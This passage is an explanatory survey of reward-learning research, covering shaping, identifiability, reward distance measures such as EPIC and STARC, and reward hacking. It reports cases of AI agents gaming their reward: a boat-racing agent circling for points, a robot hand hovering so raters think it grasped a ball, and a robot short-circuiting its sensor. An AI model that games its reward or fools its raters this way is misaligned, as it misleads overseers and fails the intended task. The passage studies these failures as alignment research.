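$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Shaping adds a state's potential to the return when the agent arrives and subtracts it, with the same discount, when the agent leaves, so the two cancel. The starting state's potential is only subtracted, because the agent 

begins there without arriving. (If a run ends, the final state must have a potential of 0.) The agent can't change where it started, so shaping lowers the return of every policy from that start by the same amount. Likewise, in every state it lowers the expected return of every action by $\Phi(s)$. The gaps between actions therefore stay the same, so the best action is still the best and even a noisily rational person would behave exactly as before.

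Reward functions that look very different can therefore fit the engineer's notes equally well. The shaped reward pays 0.9 for entering the hall, nothing for going on to the kitchen and −1 for going on to the study. A reader might conclude from these numbers that the owner wants the robot in the hall, but they predict the same choices as a reward of 1 for the kitchen. For this reason, some measures of the distance between reward functions ignore shaping.

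Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. He compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimate for every action in state $s$ is raised by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experience, both update their estimates by the same amounts, and under nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions, they choose each action with the same probability. A shaping term is therefore more like a guess about which states are promising than a goal. A bad guess doesn't change the best policy, but it can make learning very slow, so designers can test a shaping term by measuring how fast an agent learns.

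### What each kind of data leaves open

How much a person's behaviour or feedback could ever reveal is a mathematical question. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answer it for many kinds of data, assuming that the environment is known and finite and that the data are unlimited. When several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, the right one is only *partially identifiable*. These are some of their results:

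| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| The best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisily rational behaviour in every state | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of every whole run | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start |
| Noisily rational comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states |
| Noisily rational comparisons of parts of runs | Nothing |
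| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes much more |

None of these data reveal the reward for an impossible step, and data about whole runs also don't reveal the reward for steps the agent can't reach.

*Redistribution* means moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. After "left", the robot slips into the study one time in ten, so a reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 9 for the study. After "right", 0 for the kitchen and 1/9 for the study averages 0.1, the same as the kitchen reward. This new reward function gives no reward for reaching the kitchen, but it predicts the owner's choices in the hall just as well as the true one.

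The last two rows of the table show that perfect comparisons leave more of the reward function undetermined than faulty ones, because errors can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner, the study 0, and leaving the robot in the hall either 0.3 or 0.95. If she never errs when she compares single outcomes, she ranks the kitchen above the hall and the hall above the study in both cases. If she is noisily rational with $\beta = 2$, she picks the kitchen over the hall 80% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second. The difference matters because sending the robot left is worth 0.9, so she should do that if the hall is worth 0.3 but leave the robot where it is if the hall is worth 0.95. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of faulty comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the errors.

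Some ambiguity is harmless. By their criterion, data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data would serve it equally well. Most of the sources they study, including noisily rational behaviour, noisy comparisons and exact returns, are sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, since they may not show how to weigh risks.

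The same ambiguity can cause serious errors if the environment changes. Suppose someone repairs the wheels, so that "left" always leads to the kitchen and "right" always to the study. The odd reward function now gives 0 for going left and 1/9 for going right. A robot that learned it from the owner's choices would go to the study every time, although it behaved perfectly before the repair. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, redistribution can give the learned reward any average value. Their proof requires rewards that can depend on the state that follows an action. If the engineer assumes that the owner's reward depends only on the room the robot enters, the owner's choices fix the difference in reward between the two rooms at 1, and the repaired robot goes to the kitchen.

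More varied data can replace that assumption. If the engineer also watches the owner steer the repaired robot, she would be expected to press left 88% of the time under the true reward and 44% under the odd one. Skalse and colleagues show that two data sources together always reveal more about the reward than either does alone if each resolves some ambiguity that the other leaves. They suggest collecting data from several environments, because most sources within one environment leave similar ambiguities.

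### A person who may be irrational

All these results assume that the engineer knows how the owner chooses her actions based on what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked what he could learn without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The engineer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

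Any reward function will do for this, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. The owner's 80 left and 20 right presses show how:

| How she chooses | What she wants | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better button | The robot in the kitchen | −50.4 |
| Usually picks the worse button | The robot in the study | −50.4 |
| Presses left 80% of the time whatever she wants | Anything at all | −50.0 |

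The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ always gives the same policy as $(p, R)$. The third fits slightly better than the others only because its 80% matches the record exactly. A robot that acted on the second explanation would go right, with a regret of 0.8.

More observation doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the engineer knows what she would do in every situation, and the explanations still do equally well. Repairing the wheels would distinguish the true reward from the odd one above, but not her from someone who wants the opposite and plans backwards. Asking her which room she wants doesn't get round the theorem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and someone who usually picks the worse option would usually give the misleading answer. Similarly, a Reversi player who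 keeps losing may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the engineer can't justify preferring the first explanation by its simplicity. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Adding a short step that runs the planner on the reward turns a program for the pair into a program for the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The explanation "she does this whatever she wants" adds only a line or two to a description of the behaviour, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so simplicity doesn't favour the owner's real wish over its opposite.

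The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more strongly for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's wishes would have to separate such effects from her tastes in every situation. This part of the argument is informal, and the paper presents its conclusion as a conjecture. The parts about short programs also assume a reasonable programming language, and Leike and Hutter found the same difficulty with AIXI.

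Mindermann and Armstrong present their theorem as a case of Hume's principle that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is, but the two concern different questions. The theorem shows that choices alone don't reveal which room the owner wants. Hume's principle applies to whether she is right to want it, which the engineer couldn't settle even by reading her mind.

### Faulty reward signals

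An agent that learns from rewards instead of behaviour faces a similar problem if the rewards it observes may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a state's true reward from the reward the agent observes there. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward. In another, a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

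If there are no limits on how the signal can be wrong, no agent can do well in every case. The proof uses another double reversal. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the study. Either the sensor works and the kitchen is better, or the sensor reverses the rewards and the study is better. Going to the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, while going to the study has a regret of 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. Choosing by coin toss has an average regret of 0.4 in both cases. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can bring the worst-case regret below half of the largest possible regret.

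Limiting the number of faulty states does little to help. Cases can be constructed with $n$ suspect states, at most two of them faulty, where an ordinary agent's average regret per step is $1 - 1/n$, which approaches the maximum of 1 as $n$ grows. An agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward usually does just as badly, because it allows for false high readings but cannot tell which readings are false.

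The difficulty arises because, in standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. Suppose each room is worth 0 or 1, at most one room gives false readings, and a robot observes 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the study. Both readings may be right, or both rooms may be worth 0, or both may be worth 1. The readings rule out only the case in which the study is worth more than the kitchen, because both rooms would then have to be giving false readings.

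Now suppose that in each room the robot hears about both rooms, for instance from a person who comments on them. If the reports it gets in the kitchen and in the study agree that the kitchen is worth 1 and the study 0, they must be right, since at most one set can be false. If they disagreed, the robot couldn't tell which to believe, but reports from a third room would show which set is right. Everitt and colleagues prove that when at most $q$ states give false reports, an agent that can travel between all states can learn every state's true reward if it can observe each reward from more than $2q$ states, or from one state known to be reliable. They suggest that such feedback could come from watching a supervisor act, reading stories that convey people's values, and occasionally asking someone for a careful judgement.

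This works for a sensor that fails in particular places, but not for an error that is the same everywhere. If the owner mistakes the dark study for the kitchen, she will praise the study wherever the robot is when it asks her. Her reports will all contain the same mistake, so a majority vote among them won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational or mistaken people need a different analysis.

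### What the rater believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose attaching each rating to what the rater thinks she is seeing, even if she is mistaken. Their motivating case is a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because people who watched the video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. Their praise was for grasping, so a training system with information about their beliefs could reward grasping instead of hovering.

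In their theory, people judge behaviour by its features. Let $w_f$ be how much the rater values feature $f$, $x_f$ how strongly the feature is really present, and $b_f$ how strongly she believes it is. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_f w_f\, x_f \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_f w_f\, b_f$$

Someone who knows the $b$'s can work out the $w$'s from the ratings and then apply them to the $x$'s. In one of the paper's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. The stories differ in how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction they contain. Her ratings give four equations with one solution, in which her weights are −2, 2, 1 and −1. These weights predict how she would rate any other story described by these features.

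The reward model that predicted approval for "kitchen or dark" correctly predicted the owner's ratings of all 100 photographs but misdirected the robot. A second model, which assumes that she values only the kitchen and believes the dark photographs show it, predicts the same ratings but would send the robot to the kitchen. Because the ratings fit both models equally well, the engineer also needs to know what the owner thought the photographs showed.

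Even then, some weights may remain undetermined. Lang and Forré imagine a programmer who rates samples of code and never notices a security flaw in any of them. Her ratings are the same whatever she thinks of security flaws, so they fit both a reward function that rewards flaws and one that penalizes them. Adding one sample in which she notices a flaw resolves the ambiguity, even though she still misses the flaw in another sample. More generally, no ambiguity remains if the real features of every possible course of behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features she believed the samples had when she rated them.

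However, someone has to supply the list of features and a good account of the rater's beliefs. In the paper's extreme case, the only feature is "goodness", so knowing how much of it each course of behaviour contains means already knowing the answer. Lang and Forré show that the account of the rater's beliefs needn't be exact. A broader model also gives the right answer if it can reproduce everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI system, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tried it.

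### Which assumptions can be tested

Several of the assumptions behind these proofs can be tested. If the owner is noisily rational and picks the kitchen over the hall 80% of the time and the hall over the study 65% of the time, the formula predicts that she will pick the kitchen over the study about 88% of the time. If she does so 99% of the time, the formula is wrong for her. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that noisy rationality describes some human choices fairly well but fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If the owner mistakenly thought the buttons on her remote control were swapped, an engineer who used the formula would grow more and more certain that she wanted the robot in the study.

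He could test for a false belief by correcting it. If she approves of the dark photographs because she thinks they show the kitchen, she should stop approving when he tells her they show the study, but if she likes dark rooms, she should carry on. The test assumes that he knows which room the photographs show, and that neither he nor the robot is steering her answers. A sensor test has the same limitation, since he can check how many rooms give false readings only if he has another reading he trusts.

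Engineers can also try to learn a person's biases from data. Mindermann and Armstrong describe one early attempt as promising. It starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour of an agent that makes systematic errors. The same work also used supervised learning, or training on examples where the answer is known. In the hall, the engineer might pay the owner £100 each time the robot reaches the study. If she now usually presses right, it seems that she usually picks the better button, and he can use this to interpret her unpaid choices.

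This test depends on the assumption that she wants the money. Someone who hated money and usually picked the worse button would press right too. In every such test, the engineer must assume what the person wants or how she chooses in at least one case. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a normative assumption, and they think people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

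Nobody seriously doubts that most people prefer £100 to nothing, so the backwards planner is a minor practical concern. World models also need assumptions, as the example of the robot with the dogmatic prior showed. But that robot could have discovered its mistake by going right once, whereas a backwards planner with the opposite reward correctly predicts everything the person will ever do, so no observation could count against it.

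Less extreme cases cause more trouble in practice. Suppose the owner usually sends the robot to the kitchen but sends it to the study on Friday evenings. She may be tired and careless on Fridays, or she may like having it in the study then. If the engineer explains the difference to her and she says the Fridays were a mistake, her answer is good evidence, though not always decisive. In research that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, people disagreed about which choices in a famous decision puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. What people say about their own values can even depend on the order of the questions. If she says on Saturday that the Fridays were a mistake and on the next Friday that they were not, someone has to decide which answer counts.

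## Mathematical measures of how far two reward functions differ

Suppose the owner has decided about Fridays and can write down her exact target reward, which is 1 for entering the kitchen and 0 for everything else. An engineer has learned another reward function from her choices and wants to know how close it is to the target. Researchers deliberately create this situation in benchmarks by choosing a target reward, hiding it from the learning method and checking how close the method gets.

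Subtracting one reward function's values from another's is a bad way to measure how far the two differ. Doubling every reward changes the values without changing the behaviour they lead to. A function that gives a reward of 0.001 for going to the kitchen is numerically close to one that gives 0.001 for going to the study, although the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

### Training a policy as a test

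The usual way to test a learned reward function is to train a policy on it, run the policy, and add up the reward it receives under the target reward function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the *rollout method*. It takes a lot of computation, and if the policy does badly, the engineer can't tell whether the reward or the training was at fault. For example, the Eureka reward function whose policy never pressed the button may have rewarded the right thing, but in a way that the training couldn't learn from.

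A wrong reward function can also pass a rollout test. Suppose a robot's owner prefers it to be in the kitchen, then the hall, then the study, but the learned reward ranks the study second and the hall last. The robot heads for the kitchen in every test. If someone later shuts the kitchen door, it will go to the study instead of staying in the hall. Gleave and colleagues use a similar example to show that the rollout method covers only the test environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) adds that running an unproven policy can be dangerous in areas such as driving and medicine.

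Engineers can test a learned reward function on examples held back from training. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this measures accuracy only on similar data, and that an agent optimising the reward will usually end up in other situations.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the two reward functions directly, without training a policy. Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (*EPIC*), runs from 0 to 1. It ignores shaping and multiplication by a positive number, neither of which changes the best policy in any environment.

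The calculation begins by putting each reward function into a *canonical form*, a standard version that is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently at random. $\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ is the average reward for a random move out of state $s$. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers the reward for every move out of $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, so it lowers this average by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ cancels the other half of the shaping in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

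EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, whatever their scale. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

In the hall, let $R$ give 1 for any move that ends in the kitchen and 0 for any other. Let $R'$ be $2R$ plus a shaping term, with a potential of 1 for the hall, 0 for both rooms and a discount of 0.9. The canonical form needs a reward for all nine moves between the three places, including staying put, even though the robot can only make two of them. Under $R$, a random move earns 1/3 on average wherever it starts. Under $R'$ it earns −0.033 from the hall and 0.967 from either room, for an overall average of 0.633. The canonical reward under $R'$ for going from the hall to the kitchen is therefore

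$$1 + 0.9(0.967) - (-0.033) - 0.9(0.633) \approx 1.33$$

| Move | $R$ | $R'$ | Canonical $R$ | Canonical $R'$ | Canonical $-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Hall to study | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0.9 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

The raw values of $R$ and $R'$ have little in common, but the canonical form of $R'$ is exactly double that of $R$ on all nine moves, so the correlation between the canonical forms is 1 and the distance is 0. The canonical form of $-R$ is the negative of that of $R$, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

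The engineer must also choose a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much each move counts in the correlation. If all nine moves count equally, the distance between the kitchen reward and the study reward is 0.87, because both functions give the same reward to moves that end in the hall. If only the robot's two real moves count, the distance is 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. If $R_A$ is the target, and an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$ instead, its regret is at most

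$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the target's rewards (their root mean square). $K$ is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to moves that either best policy often makes. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, so it also applies to environments nobody has tested. But the limit is loose. In the hall, with equal coverage, $K$ is 16.2 and the limit comes to about 1,500 times the distance. Since no policy can lose more than 0.8, the theorem promises nothing until the distance falls below about 0.0005. Its main use is to show that regret must vanish as the distance goes to zero.

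Gleave and colleagues therefore also tested whether the distance predicts how well policies do in practice. In their main experiment, a simulated point must get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. They gave several learning methods data generated from the true reward, then trained nine policies on each resulting reward function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
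|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

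Except for Mirage, the distance clearly separates the good reward functions from the bad ones. It doesn't rank the good ones reliably, since the function learned from comparisons gave the best return in the changed maze. The two inverse reinforcement learning methods also trained a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. But new policies trained on the two learned reward functions fail, so an engineer who checked only the original policies would have wrongly accepted both functions.

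Gleave and colleagues designed the reward function Mirage to make the measure fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so they give a distance of only 0.017, lower than for any of the learned functions. Mixing in the moves of an expert, who often gets around the wall, raises the distance to 0.397. The rollout method has a similar weakness, because it also doesn't assess rewards in places the test never reaches.

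In a smaller grid, two reward functions, Path and Cliff, had the same best policy when every move worked as intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. When moves could slip, the best policy for Cliff changed to a safer route that lost 1 point but avoided a fall that would lose 4. A rollout on the non-slip grid would not have shown this difference.

### Comparing rewards on possible moves

To find the canonical form, an engineer needs the reward for every move between two states, including impossible moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing the form exactly is feasible only in small environments, so engineers have to estimate it from samples in larger ones. Impossible moves cause few problems for a reward function written by hand, because the rule usually covers them, but a learned reward function has never had data about them. Wulfe and colleagues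 give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The reward a network assigns to that move is close to arbitrary, yet it affects the EPIC distance.

Their own measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or *DARD*, uses a world model to avoid most such moves:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

The formula looks almost the same as EPIC's, but $S'$ is now a state that the world model predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is one it predicts after $s'$. The last term can still involve moves that aren't quite possible, because $S''$ need not follow from $S'$, but both states are close to the original move. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

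Wulfe and colleagues tested both measures in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls an agent steers towards a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher a robot arm reaches for a target. One of their reward functions was a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and random noise on impossible ones. These are the results with coverage from random actions:

| Environment and reward function | DARD | EPIC | Return |
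|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: true reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Balls: noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.64 | 12.2 |
| Balls: learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
| Balls: learned from comparisons | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: true reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher: noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: learned from reward labels | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: learned from comparisons | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

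EPIC gave large distances to functions that trained excellent policies. In Reacher, it also put the function learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward function than the one learned from labels, although policies trained on the comparison-based function earned less than half as much reward. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin. In Reacher, a function with a DARD distance of 0.06 led to a huge loss of reward, while one with a distance of 0.11 in Bouncing Balls led to none. The distances seem useful for ranking reward functions within one environment, but an engineer couldn't accept every function below a fixed cutoff such as 0.1.

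DARD lacks EPIC's protection against changes in the environment. It assumes that the transition probabilities the agent faces will be close to those in the world model, and a poor world model can make two different reward functions look alike. In these tests, learned world models mostly gave nearly the same distances as accurate ones. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward is then larger than the real differences. This happens, for example, when a robot takes tiny steps towards a goal. They did not prove a bound on regret.

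### STARC

Shaping and scaling leave behaviour unchanged. In a known environment, so does redistribution, because it keeps each action's average reward the same. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to ignore all three.

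The calculation has three steps: canonicalise, normalise and compare. One way to do the canonicalising uses the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

Averaging over the next state $S'$ removes redistribution, and the values remove shaping. Under the kitchen reward, a robot in the hall that chooses at random has an expected return of 0.5. Going left has an expected return of 0.9 and going right 0.1, so their canonical rewards are 0.4 and −0.4. The table also includes the odd reward function that gives 0 for the kitchen, 9 for the study after "left" and 1/9 for the study after "right".

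| Reward function | Left | Right | Left, normalised | Right, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen reward | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Study reward | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Odd reward | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Normalising divides each list by its length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that scale no longer matters. STARC then takes the straight-line distance between the normalised lists. This distance is 0 between the kitchen reward and the odd reward, and 2, the maximum, between the kitchen reward and the study reward. Other versions of STARC measure length and distance differently.

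To state what a distance guarantees, take any two policies of which $R_2$ rates the second at least as highly as the first, and see how much is lost under $R_1$ by moving from the first to the second. Let $W$ be the largest such loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst policy under $R_1$. Apart from the degenerate case in which $R_1$ makes all policies equally good, Skalse and colleagues prove that

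$$L\, d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; W \;\le\; U\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

for positive constants $L$ and $U$ that don't depend on the two reward functions. The upper limit means that a small distance rules out a large loss. The lower limit means that a large distance is never a false alarm in this worst-case sense, because some pair of policies really does lead to a large loss. Any other measure with limits of both kinds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. However, $L$ and $U$ depend on the environment and may be far apart, so the theorem doesn't tell an engineer how small a distance is small enough.

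One experiment tested how well the measures perform on average by comparing 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC. Measuring length differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. One combination of such choices lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

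In continuous environments such as Reacher, the researchers could only estimate the distance from samples. Their estimates ranked various reward functions correctly, from 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward to 1.71 for the true reward's exact opposite. But the actual distance to the shaped copy is 0. Sampling noise only adds to the estimated distance, so the estimates are better for comparing reward functions than for judging any one of them.

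### Why both theorems about EPIC hold

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has no upper limit of the kind STARC has. A modified hall shows how this can be consistent with the theorem of Gleave and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. In this version, the kitchen reward and the study reward both include the same bonus. After "left", the bonus is 100 for reaching the kitchen and −900 for reaching the study, and after "right", it is 100 for the study and −900 for the kitchen. With the usual slips, the bonus averages 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0 in either direction, so a robot with the kitchen reward still goes left and a robot with the study reward still goes right. Each does as badly as possible under the other's reward, so $W$ is 1. But the shared bonus is so large that it dominates the correlation, and with equal coverage the EPIC distance is only 0.0009.

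EPIC's theorem still holds because its limit on regret grows with the typical size of the rewards. That size is about 520 here, compared with 0.58 for the plain kitchen reward, so the theorem allows a regret of over 1,000. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured against the most that the choice of policy can change the total reward, which is only 0.8 here. This seems right for an engineer who wants to know how much of the task a robot will get wrong. The bonus is contrived, but a program that trades shares also has large gains and losses that mostly cancel.

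EPIC also sets no lower limit on the loss from optimizing one reward function in place of another. Skalse and colleagues give an example of two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment but still have a positive EPIC distance. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC does set a lower limit, because it applies to one environment at a time and measures loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns possible there.

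This makes STARC less useful as a warning about change. The STARC distance between the kitchen reward and the odd reward is 0, which is correct while the robot's wheels slip in the hall. If someone repairs the wheels, the robot goes to the study under the odd reward, and the recalculated distance is 2, the maximum. The EPIC distance is 0.81 even before the repair, assuming equal coverage. STARC is probably the better choice for an engineer who knows where the robot will work, but an engineer who doesn't know has reason to look at EPIC as well.

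### Low error and high regret

Most engineers who train reward models look at the average error on test data instead of calculating these distances. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error above zero, however small, there are realistic data distributions that allow a reward model to reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret.

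Suppose the hall also has a door to the cellar, which the robot can always get through. The owner wants the robot in the kitchen, so the cellar is worth 0 to her. The engineer collects 1,000 runs, in which the robot goes left or right about equally often and enters the cellar once. His reward model is right about the kitchen and the study but gives the cellar a reward of 2. Its average error on the data is 2/1,000, or 0.002, so it appears very accurate. But a robot that optimises this reward model goes to the cellar every time and has a regret of 0.9, the largest possible.

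With these data, an average error below 0.0009 would have been safe, because the model would then value the cellar at less than 0.9, which is what the robot can expect from going left. But if the robot had entered the cellar only once in 10,000 runs, the same mistake would have produced an average error of 0.0002, which is below that threshold. The engineer can't choose a safe threshold without knowing how rarely his data cover the places where the reward model might be wrong. Rare coverage also made EPIC's distance for Mirage misleadingly small.

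Engineers often try to prevent this by penalising a policy for moving too far from a reference policy, typically the one that produced the data. This is common when training language models on human feedback. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain, because a large enough error in the reward for a rare outcome can outweigh the penalty. The penalty still helps with smaller errors.

### Unhackable rewards

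One might hope for a proxy that is imperfect but harmless, in the sense that improving a policy by the proxy never makes it worse by the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this precise. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

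where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may fail to notice an improvement but never prefers the worse policy.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic only is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom only is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. When the rooms differ in value, a proxy that treats them as equal may or may not be hackable, depending on their true values. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, that proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom,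 worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These harmless cases disappear if the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, always cleaning the attic and nothing else earns 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten earns 0.9. The owner prefers the second policy, valuing it at 1.9 and the first at 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, when all random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them rates all policies equally.

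A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function defines a direction in which return rises fastest as those frequencies change. Unless two reward functions share the same direction, some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because the same argument applies within that smaller region. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, every reward function has some unhackable partner, meaning that no switch between policies raises one return while lowering the other, that isn't trivial or equivalent to it.

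Skalse and colleagues infer that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone relies on it. They also infer that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, can't safely stand in for everything people care about. They acknowledge that these conclusions depend on a very strict definition, under which a proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, including pairs that training would never come across. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function wouldn't reward that.

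*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a weaker requirement, that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that some reference policy visits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) defines such a proxy as hackable if the policy that is best for it does worse than the reference policy by the true reward. Suppose the reference robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean each room, and so cleans 1.5 rooms on average. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is then not hackable, because the policies it rates best clean at least two rooms. The cellar reward is hackable, even though its correlation with the owner's reward on the 1,000 runs is about 0.99, because it leads to a return of 0, while the robot that produced the data averaged about 0.5.

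This definition is closer to what engineers worry about, although passing the test guarantees only that optimising the proxy won't make things worse than before. Both the strict and the weaker definition show that a reward function can agree with the target nearly everywhere in the data and still be bad to optimise.

### When nobody has the target reward

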